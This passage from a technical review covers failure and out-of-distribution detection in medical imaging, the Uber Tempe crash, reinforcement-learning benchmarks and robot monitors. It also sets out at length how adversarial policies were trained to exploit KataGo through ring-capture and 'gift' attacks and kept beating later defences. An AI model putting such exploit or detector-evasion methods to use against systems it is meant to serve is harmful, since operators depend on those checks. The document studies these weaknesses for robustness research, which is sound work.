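The detectors miss marks that make the classifier less accurate. Purple ink, the most common colour in the collection, lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points, and black ink lowered it by 9. Even with a threshold that rejects one in five clean photographs, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 57% of the photographs with ink unlike the lesion and 24% of those with red ink. Mahalanobis distance accepted 64% and 54%, respectively. A clinic could not rely on either detector for any colour of ink, which matters more than the difference in miss rates between colours.

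The classifier is still right about roughly three quarters of the marked photographs, so a perfect detector of marks would also reject many correct diagnoses. A clinic that expects ink can train a small network to find it. The effect matters more for marks that nobody has thought of, but it is uncertain how far a result about the colour of ink and charts applies to those. Anthony and colleagues left out large pretrained models because their training data probably included these public photographs or similar ones, so the study doesn't show whether broader features would reduce the effect.

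A hospital can also look for wrong outputs directly, whether or not the input is unusual. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) did this for a system that outlines the liver on CT scans and was already in use at a cancer centre in Houston. Three readers graded the outlines on 500 scans, 100 of them from outside hospitals, and classed 18 as failures because they needed major editing. The usual scores detected these failures poorly. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.64 on the internal scans and 0.60 on the external ones, and the energy score had 0.55 and 0.37.

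A measure of disagreement did much better. Each of the system's five networks draws its own outline. Bennett and colleagues measured what share of one outline's surface lies within 2 mm of another, averaged this over all pairs of networks, and flagged scans with low agreement. The AUROC was 0.97 on the internal scans and 1.00 on the external ones, and the detector caught all 18 failures. It also raised about 68 false alarms, which is manageable if the alternative is to check all 500 scans by hand. Because there were only 18 failures, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%.

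This limits what the skin photographs can show, because a method can be poor at detecting strange inputs and still be good at detecting bad outputs. But the liver study did not test stray marks. Its failures came mostly from changes in or around the organ, such as an enlarged left lobe, cysts and metastases, where several networks are likely to draw different outlines. Networks can also differ at many more points in an outline than in a single label of benign or malignant. In the skin study, an ensemble of five networks reached only 72% on dissimilar ink when scored by its confidence rather than by disagreement among its members.

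Setting the threshold for the liver system required another 400 scans, on which a radiologist had found 52 failures. Bennett and colleagues warn that a hospital may have to repeat this work whenever it updates the model, and that there will be fewer failures to calibrate with as the model improves.

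## Vehicles, robots and game agents in a changed environment

A car or robot receives a stream of inputs, and how they change over time can matter more than any single input. An unusually well-documented example is the March 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

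### The crash in Tempe

Uber's software was driving the car at about 44 mph at night when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked her until the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
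| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. The usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. An object in the class "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. The software discarded an object's past positions whenever its class changed, so each time it reclassified the woman, it lost the positions that would have shown she was crossing the road.

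Consistently labelling her a "pedestrian" might have helped, because the software could then have predicted from her observed speed that she would cross. But it assigned goals only to pedestrians near a crosswalk, and the NTSB concluded that the design did not allow for people who cross elsewhere. This is structural novelty, because the software's rules left out a whole kind of behaviour.

The car could have stopped in time if the software had recognised the emergency sooner. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car at this speed needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, but only about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds, when the software first registered an emergency. The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added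 because it worried about false alarms. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

This was a limit of the system's categories, and the NTSB does not describe a failed OOD detector. The class "other" worked rather like an OOD flag because it marked an object as unknown, and the software put the woman in it several times. But the software was programmed to predict that unknown objects would not move. A more sensitive detector would have changed little unless Uber had also programmed a safer response to unknown objects.

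The NTSB named the distracted human operator as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber's software also switched off Volvo's emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's path. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised version would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

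### A cart-pole with a weaker motor

The cart-pole, a standard test problem in control, shows more exactly what a sequence of inputs can reveal. A cart on a track must keep a hinged pole upright by pushing itself left or right. Four numbers describe its state: the cart's position $x$ and velocity $\dot{x}$, and the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\dot{\theta}$. In the usual simulation, the cart weighs 1 kg, the pole weighs 0.1 kg and is 1 metre long, and each push lasts 0.02 seconds. If everything is at rest with the pole upright, a push of $F$ newtons changes the two velocities by

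$$\Delta\dot{x} = 0.0195\,F, \qquad \Delta\dot{\theta} = -0.0293\,F.$$

The normal push of 10 newtons produces velocities of 0.195 m/s and −0.293 rad/s. If the motor wears out and delivers only 7 newtons, the velocities become 0.137 m/s and −0.205 rad/s. The cart passes through such states all the time in normal operation, so a detector that scores single states raises no alarm.

A detector that scores transitions compares the new state with a prediction:

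$$A_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}(s_t, a_t)\rVert,$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $\hat{s}$ is a model of the normal dynamics. Here the angular velocity differs from its prediction by 0.088 rad/s. If the model's errors normally have a standard deviation of 0.02, this is more than four standard deviations, and the detector can flag the first push.

The single-state detector needs only a collection of familiar states. The transition detector also needs a record of the actions, a model that predicts the next state, and the normal size of the model's errors. Neither needs an example of a worn motor. But the transition detector can react only after an action has revealed the change. If boxes have started to stick together, a robot's predictions stay accurate until it pushes one box against another.

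Some changes are too small to detect in one step. If gravity rises from 9.8 to 11 m/s² while the pole leans by 3 degrees, the angular velocity after one step changes by only 0.002 rad/s, a tenth of the normal error. Averaging over $n$ steps shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the difference takes about 1,600 steps to reach four standard deviations, even if the pole leans that far the whole time, and a standard run lasts 500 steps.

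A common way to accumulate weak evidence is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + A_t - k).$$

The constant $k$ is slightly above the normal average score, and the detector raises an alarm when the sum $C_t$ passes a threshold $h$. With a normal average of 1.0, $k = 1.1$ and $h = 2$, the sum usually stays close to zero. If the average score rises to 1.3, the sum grows by about 0.2 per step and triggers an alarm after about ten steps, even if no single score looks unusual. The drawback is the delay, during which the robot continues to act.

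### Benchmarks for changed dynamics

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, turned this kind of example into a benchmark for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. They used seven simulated environments, including the cart-pole, a lunar lander and several walking robots. For each environment, they recorded 10,000 normal runs of a trained agent and 1,000 runs with each of eight anomalies, which began at a random moment and lasted until the run ended. Four anomalies were sensor faults, such as added noise or a sensor stuck at zero. The other four changed the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, different gravity and altered body parts. They avoided changes that made the agent fail at once, because those are trivial to detect.

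Their detectors predicted future observations from past ones and used an ensemble's average error as the score. The table gives results for four of the environments, averaged over the anomalies of each type. AUROC is also averaged over four kinds of prediction model. Reward is a percentage of the agent's normal reward.

| Environment | Reward, sensor faults | AUROC, sensor faults | Reward, changed dynamics | AUROC, changed dynamics |
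|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 87 | 92.8 | 82 | 80.8 |
| Lunar lander | 69 | 92.2 | 49 | 79.9 |
| Ant | 66 | 95.8 | 61 | 77.2 |
| Hopper | 71 | 94.8 | 57 | 78.7 |

In these environments, changed dynamics did more damage than sensor faults and were harder to detect. A sensor fault corrupts the observation directly, but a change in dynamics can affect the detector's score only by altering the next state.

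The CUSUM alarms came on average five to seven steps after a change, but about 10% of normal steps also triggered one, or about 50 false alarms in a run of 500 steps. Danesh and Fern wrote that the false alarm rate would have to fall by orders of magnitude for practical use. Memory of earlier observations improved detection. In one environment, AUROC fell from 89 to 78 when they replaced the model's recurrent memory with a short window of recent observations. A slowly drifting sensor was easier to detect when the model predicted 10 or 20 steps ahead, because a small error then had time to grow.

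The AUROC figures in the table may be somewhat too favourable, because AUROC was computed by comparing the steps after the change with the steps before it in the same run. A detector that only counted time steps would therefore score a perfect 100, and prediction errors that grow during a run for unrelated reasons would also raise the score.

Three years later, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that most benchmarks used noise that was independent from one step to the next, or a constant change such as different gravity. Real faults often persist and develop. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, produces a series of related errors. They generated such anomalies with an autoregressive process, in its simplest form

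$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\phi$ sets how much of the last value carries over. They added this noise either to the agent's observations, which they call a sensory anomaly, or to the underlying state before each transition, which they call a semantic one because it changes the dynamics. (For image classifiers, "semantic" refers to new classes instead.)

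An idealized case shows why one-step prediction can miss an anomaly of this kind. Suppose a sensor normally has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best prediction of the noise is always zero, so the typical error is 1. Now suppose the noise becomes correlated over time, with $\phi = 0.95$, but keeps the same standard deviation. The old model still predicts zero, and each error has the same distribution as before, so a detector that scores each error separately has an AUROC of 0.5. Only the correlation between successive errors changes. Over 50 steps, it would normally be within about 0.3 of zero, but now it is close to 0.95.

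Nasvytis and colleagues report that leading detectors failed on the correlated anomalies they tested. Their detector, DEXTER, computes many statistics from a stretch of observations, such as its peaks, frequencies and autocorrelations. It then uses isolation forests, which score a point by how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest. DEXTER detected the anomalies more reliably than the older methods, and adding CUSUM reduced the number of steps it needed. It doesn't require anyone to specify the anomaly in advance, but it can detect only changes that alter at least one of its statistics.

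These benchmarks used small simulated worlds with only a handful of numbers as input. Researchers have since refined both the definition of the problem and the tests. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews this work and credits Prashant and colleagues (2025) with defining an OOD transition by a shift in the transition probabilities. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests eight detectors on nine anomalies in the lunar lander. Its negatives are matched in time, which, taken literally, means that it compares anomalous steps with normal steps from the same point in a run. A detector that only counts steps would then do no better than chance.

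### Prediction error and harmless noise

The same idea works with video if a world model, a network that predicts what a robot will observe next, takes the place of the cart-pole equations. But a prediction can be wrong for two reasons. For a single number, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s' - \hat{s})^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(s' \mid s, a)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[s' \mid s, a] - \hat{s}\big)^2}_{\text{model error}},$$

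where $s'$ is the actual next value. A change in the dynamics usually raises the second term. The first term rises whenever the outcome becomes less predictable, whether or not this affects the task. Suppose that the normal squared error is 1. A lamp that starts to flicker adds 3 to the variance, which makes the score 4. An object that slips in the robot's gripper shifts the average outcome by 1, which makes the score only 2. Any threshold low enough to catch the slip will also flag the lamp.

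A model that predicts how uncertain each outcome is can discount noise that was present in its training data, such as leaves moving outside a window, but not new noise, such as a lamp that began to flicker today. Disagreement within an ensemble is less sensitive to familiar noise, but the networks may still disagree about new noise because it produces unfamiliar inputs. Prediction error can also be too low to reveal a fault. If a camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture, a model that predicts little change between frames will make almost no error.

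In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) used world models to monitor a robot that reads gauges in offices and industrial sites. They trained one model on 14 videos of successful readings and another on 14 videos of known failures, such as a hidden needle. A video that fits only the first model counts as a success, one that fits only the second counts as a known failure, and one that fits neither counts as OOD. The OOD test videos contained glare, shadows and blur. These prevented a reading, so an alarm was useful, though they might be harmless to another robot.

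The best practical score was the error in predicting the next frame in a compressed representation, which correctly classified about 91% of the videos in each of the three groups. The pixel-level reconstruction error detected only 49% of the OOD videos. Ho and colleagues attribute this to the video compressor, which had been pretrained to reconstruct almost anything. The diffusion model in an earlier section similarly restored textures it had never seen. Mahalanobis distance detected every OOD video, but Ho and colleagues warn that it tends to overfit the calibration data and can then flag valid readings that merely look different.

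### Conformal thresholds

The thresholds in this experiment came from conformal prediction, a method that can limit false alarms without any assumption about the shape of the score's distribution. As with the distance threshold described earlier, the engineer sorts the scores of $n$ familiar examples, here whole new runs with one score each. For a tolerable false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

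$$m = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

If the next familiar run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of all $n+1$ runs is equally probable, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. The score therefore has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of exceeding the threshold. With 45 calibration runs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 42nd score. A new familiar run exceeds it only if its score ranks in the top four of 46, which has a probability of 8.7%.

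This controls the rate of false alarms per run, which is more useful than controlling it per step. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, more than 99% of 500-step runs would contain at least one. Ho and colleagues took the highest score in each video because neighbouring frames are too alike to count as separate evidence.

A conformal threshold, like any threshold set only from familiar data, does not limit the miss rate. When Ho and colleagues raised the threshold from the 90% to the 95% quantile of the calibration scores, the share of OOD videos that they detected fell from 91% to 77%. At the 100% quantile, they detected none. The higher thresholds also reduced the share of successes that they classified correctly, because more successes also fitted the failure model.

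The guarantee on false alarms also no longer holds when ordinary operation drifts from the calibration data. A new operator, different light or a worn joint can raise every score while the robot still works well. Ho and colleagues therefore claim no guarantee for their thresholds and treat the quantile as a setting to tune. Recalibration would restore the guarantee, but only if someone notices the need for it and can confirm that the new runs are normal.

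*PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) tested FAIL-Detect, an established method that combines an OOD score with conformal thresholds designed to control false alarms. In the test, a robot carries an object on a flat plate at full speed, and a run fails if the object falls off. FAIL-Detect caught every failure in nine combinations of score and control policy, but only 37–39% of its alarms in simulation and 48–51% on a real robot were genuine.

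In all nine combinations, precision also equalled overall accuracy. When a detector misses no failures but raises some false alarms, the two can be equal only if it flags every successful run. FAIL-Detect therefore flagged every run, and did so early, after 8–27% of the movement in simulation and 20–30% on the real robot. A false-alarm rate of 100% means that the condition behind the guarantee did not hold here, although it is unclear which difference between calibration and test runs caused this.

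### Relations between objects

Shangguan and colleagues measure something closer to the failure itself. Their system, PREFAIL, uses two cameras and the robot's joint data to track how the object moves relative to the plate. To train it, they replayed failed runs with an emergency stop at different moments until they found the last moment at which stopping still saved the object. An alarm is useless after that moment and wastes time if it comes long before. They report better accuracy and better-timed alarms than FAIL-Detect. However, PREFAIL is trained on recorded failures of one kind, so it should not be expected to detect unfamiliar ones.

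*RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) still uses OOD detection but applies it only to selected parts of the scene. Ordinary detectors, it observes, can react to a harmless change in the background and miss a small but serious error in how the robot handles an object. The system represents the scene as pairs, such as the gripper and a cup, or the cup and its saucer. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, identifies the relevant pairs in recordings of successful runs and ranks how important each pair is at each stage. Each pair has its own OOD detector, and an unusual score counts only while that pair is important.

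On three real tasks, this gave a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best older method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes accepted, so guessing gives 50%. The improvement is worthwhile, but the detector still misjudges about a quarter of the runs. The list of pairs also limits what it can detect, because the list comes from successful demonstrations. If a person's hand entered the workspace, no detector would monitor the relation between the hand and the gripper, and the hand could trigger an alarm only by disturbing one of the listed pairs.

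### Task progress as a signal

Some recent robots use one large vision-language-action (VLA) model for many tasks. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue that density-based and distance-based detectors memorize the tasks they were trained on and generalize poorly to others. They propose checking instead whether the robot is making progress on its task.

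They trained a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to estimate the fraction of a task that remains. This fraction falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The detector compares the estimate $\hat{\tau}_t$ with the value that would be normal at time $t$:

$$V_t = \hat{\tau}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is the usual duration of the task. Suppose that a task normally takes 100 steps and the robot gets stuck at step 25. The estimate stays at 0.75 while the normal value continues to fall. With a threshold of 0.2, the detector raises an alarm at step 46.

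The detector was tested in simulation by adding noise, blur, a colour shift or an obstruction to the camera images partway through a run. The table compares the AUROC on tasks used to train the detectors and on tasks withheld from them. The first two result columns are for scores given each time the robot plans its next movements, and the last two are for whole runs, each represented by its highest score. VAE is a variational autoencoder. SAFE-MLP is a classifier trained on labelled examples of both normal and corrupted runs.

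| Detector | Each moment, training tasks | Each moment, withheld tasks | Whole run, training tasks | Whole run, withheld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 0.796 | 0.833 | 0.910 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.986 | 0.859 | 0.775 | 0.719 |
| VAE | 0.859 | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.917 | 0.935 | 0.904 | 0.917 |

Mahalanobis distance loses almost 13 points on withheld tasks when it scores single moments, which supports the criticism that it memorizes. It still does slightly better there than task progress. Task progress does better on whole runs, where a single odd moment in a normal run can distort a distance score. SAFE-MLP does even better on withheld tasks, but it needs examples of what can go wrong. When Bhardwaj and colleagues trained SAFE-MLP without two of the four kinds of image corruption, its whole-run AUROC on those two was 0.894, compared with 0.960 for task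 progress.

All of this evidence comes from simulation and one family of models. The anomalies tested were corrupted images, and the rules of the environment did not change. A stall in progress might well reveal changed dynamics too, since a robot whose gripper has lost its hold usually stops making progress. The detector also has to be given the normal duration of each task, so a robot that works slowly but correctly could trigger a false alarm.

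A robot can also make steady progress on the wrong task. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the fruit named in the instruction, for example from a pear to a peach, and left the scene unchanged. In all ten runs, the robot still reached for the original fruit. The probe's estimate of remaining work was also nearly the same under both instructions, because it relied on the images and not the text. A robot that fetches the wrong fruit in this way moves through a familiar scene at the normal pace, so the detector has no unusual signal to flag. A second probe, trained with mismatched instructions, did respond to the text, but on ordinary runs it explained only 33% of the variation in progress, compared with 95% for the first.

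## A Go program trained on its own games

A Go program receives the whole board as its input, so it cannot miss a danger because a sensor failed to detect it. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

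The programmer David Wu published KataGo in 2019. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a second program that plays like a beginner but beats KataGo in almost every game. For most of a game it loses this way, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99%.

### Learning from self-play

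KataGo uses the method of AlphaZero, an earlier program that learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. Its neural network has two main outputs. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives each legal move $a$ in position $s$ a probability, and the value $v(s)$ estimates the chance of winning. A tree search uses both to look ahead. It adds one position at a time, and wherever KataGo is to move, it follows the move with the highest

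$$\bar{V}(a) + \alpha\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(a)},$$

where $\bar{V}(a)$ is the average value of the positions found so far behind move $a$, $N(a)$ is the number of those positions, $N(s)$ is the total for all moves from $s$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the policy recommends but the search has neglected. Each added position counts as one visit. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo surpasses the best human players at about 128 visits per move.

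During training the program plays both sides. The policy learns to imitate the search's choices, and the value learns to predict the winner. If $z$ is 1 when the player to move goes on to win and 0 otherwise, one can write the loss for the value as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\big[-z\log v(s) - (1-z)\log(1-v(s))\big],$$

where $d$ is the distribution of positions in the program's own games. A kind of position that makes up one in a million of them has a millionth of the weight in this average, so training does little to correct a mistake about it.

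Even when such a position comes up, the result of the game may not reveal the mistake, because both players use the same network. Suppose a group is doomed against correct play, but the program finds the winning attack in only one of every 100 games. The group's owner wins the other 99, and $v(s)$ settles near 0.99. After 10,000 such games, the statistical error of this estimate is about 0.1 percentage points. More games make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to the position's value under correct play. The estimate is well calibrated as long as the program plays only against itself.

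Wang and colleagues point out that idealized versions of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, and the KataGo network they attacked had trained on about 57 million games. Self-play tends to remove the weaknesses that are easy to discover, leaving those that a copy of the program seldom exploits.

### An opponent trained to find mistakes

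To find such weaknesses, Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network and trained an adversary in games against it. The adversary started from random parameters and learned only from its own turns, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required running the network but not seeing its parameters. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it improved.

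A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo running without search by getting it to pass too early. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning after its last move was always above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the estimate was so wrong because these games differed greatly from KataGo's self-play. The adversary's value network, which had trained on such games, estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6% when the true rate was 98.8%, so the board contained enough information for an accurate prediction. A rule that forbids early passing stopped this attack completely.

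They then trained another adversary against KataGo with that rule in place, and it learned to exploit a different weakness. The adversary places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred or so moves, the adversary encloses the ring from outside, then fills its last liberties and captures it all. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189 with a move that even a near-beginner might have found, and it would still have won by a wide margin.

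Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 test games to this adversary. At 4,096 visits per move it lost 95.7% of 1,052 games, and without the passing rule it lost 97.3% of 1,000, so the rule did not cause the weakness. The adversary won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at ten million. Each of these two figures comes from only 50 games, so the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. A ten-million-visit search takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

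The adversary plays poorly against other opponents. A novice on the research team beat it, and it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Its training used 14% as much computation as KataGo's, but less than 2% as many games.

A deeper search does not solve the problem, because it evaluates each new position with the same network. Until a line of play reaches the capture, the network rates the positions along it as winning for KataGo, so the search tends not to explore it further. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a correct move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. By then the adversary had trained against deeper searches and set traps that took longer to close.

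Other networks share the weakness. The team's Go expert learned the attack from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against an independently run version of KataGo, then won again after giving it a head start of nine stones. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that learned by self-play. It had never trained against either, and even the best human players almost never beat them. An early version of KataGo was harder to exploit than the strong ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that it often saved its groups by accident, because it made unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead.

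### Confidence before the capture

In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. Wang and colleagues measured the error with the loss given earlier. When the adversary wins, a KataGo estimate of 50% gives a loss of $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$, and an estimate of 99% gives $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. For most of the game, the loss was higher than in KataGo's self-play, and it came close to the self-play level only 40 to 50 moves from the end.

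Some of this extra loss does not reflect a misjudged position. Halfway through the analysed game, KataGo had a winning position, and it lost because it later failed to defend the ring. The clearest misjudgements come after the last chance to save the ring. In two samples of 25 lost games, the capture came an average of six moves after that point in one sample and eight in the other. An estimate that falls only one move before the capture has therefore been badly wrong for several moves.

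The estimate is also badly miscalibrated against this adversary, since KataGo lost about 96 games in a hundred.

Wang and colleagues did not test a separate OOD detector, so the evidence concerns only the confidence of KataGo's value estimate. A warning system that waited for this confidence to drop would usually have reacted too late. A density or distance score computed from the network's features might have done better, since the adversary plays strange moves from the start. But beginners also play strange moves, and KataGo beats them easily, so a detector that flagged every strange game would raise many false alarms. A useful detector would have to react specifically to the ring.

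### One stone's difference

The network does detect the ring. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones, where the difference closes or breaks a ring without changing the best next move or the fate of any group. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of one stone alters the score by at most a point but dramatically changes KataGo's evaluation. The activations for the two positions are fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three of the 256 channels differ across the entire board.

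The same channels stood out in the other pairs, though more faintly in one where the ring was safe from capture. They did not stand out in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the moved stone did not affect it. Wang and colleagues also found that, on the same position, these channels differed between the original network and a later one that had trained on ring positions.

The network can therefore represent whether the ring is closed, and a detector that reads its features could in principle react when the ring closes. It could still miss the ring if the features before and after closing both fall within the range of ordinary games. The evidence on the cause is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues caution that layer 26 may not be the root of the problem, because differences between the original and retrained networks are already pronounced around layer 21. They did not test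 whether altering the channels would change the evaluation.

The paper reports an explanation proposed by Wu. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to count its liberties, which it does by passing information from stone to stone through its layers. In a ring, this information comes back to where it started, and the network counts the same liberties again. A ring with three liberties might then look as safe as a group with six or nine. The explanation fits the paired positions, since breaking the ring would stop the double counting, but it remains a hypothesis. Wu also noted that such rings are very rare in normal play, which would explain why self-play had not corrected the mistake.

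### Training against the attack

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. He chose the positions by hand and spent hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. He was unsure whether such a "tiny rate" would have any effect, but it did, and by May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits.

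Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the repaired networks. The adversary learned to build the ring along the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner, and won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. Its win rate against the unrepaired network fell from 97% to 56%, so it had adapted to the repair rather than become stronger overall.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more ring positions, and tried two further defences. The table gives the adversary's win rate in each test and its total training computation as a percentage of that used for the defended network. The original attack appears here at 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimated KataGo's training computation to be higher than Wang and colleagues did.

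| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate (%) | Adversary's computation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
| None (2022) | Ring | 10 million | 72 | 10 |
| Seeded positions (May 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 47 | 13 |
| Seeded positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| Seeded positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| Seeded positions (December 2023) | Ring | 65,536 | 27 | 13 |
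| Seeded positions (May 2024) | Ring | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| Seeded positions (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, final adversary | 4,096 | 59 | 26 |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, final adversary | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81 | 5 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

The seeded positions made KataGo harder to beat at high visit counts, but they did not remove the weakness. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version built a larger, oblong ring. Tseng and colleagues produced this adversary by retraining an existing one, and the retraining alone took less than 1% of the computation used to train the network it defeated. They also found a "gift" attack that involves no ring. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier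 position. This attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

In **iterated adversarial training**, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo first played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest in ordinary self-play, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained against. But the last adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained without access to the intermediate rounds, won 81% at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. The retrained network was also weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the network it started from.

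The third defence tests an explanation of the weakness. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. According to Tseng and colleagues, Wu suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule may fail for larger groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a **vision transformer**, which can relate distant points directly, entirely through self-play. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. An adversary retrained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had not trained against a transformer, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

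The percentage for computation in the last row of the table is high mostly because the transformer received so little training. Retraining the adversary took about 410 days on a single graphics processor, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause and that self-play is a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. The transformer result is evidence against the convolutional explanation, although they concede that a much deeper transformer might behave differently. They argue for self-play by elimination. Every network they attacked had learned by self-play, so the experiments don't compare it with other training methods.

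They also write that these programs fail to represent ring shapes. This is hard to reconcile with the activations that Wang and colleagues found, because a network that responds differently when a ring closes represents the ring in some form. It may instead lack a general rule for counting a ring's liberties across different sizes and surroundings. This would explain why training on some rings gives so little protection against others, even though people find all these variants about equally easy to defend against. Making ring positions familiar did not by itself make KataGo's judgement of them reliable. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results do not show how well a 2026 version would defend itself.

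### Self-play labels checked by a solver

Nobody can compute the correct result of an arbitrary Go position, so the labels that self-play produces are hard to check. Most text that language models generate for their own training is also hard to check. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) uses two games that have exact solvers, Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to line up four. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns picking a square and removing it along with all the squares below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

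The Chomp solver gives every position $s$ a Grundy number,

$$g(s) = \operatorname{mex}\{g(s') : s' \text{ follows from } s \text{ in one move}\},$$

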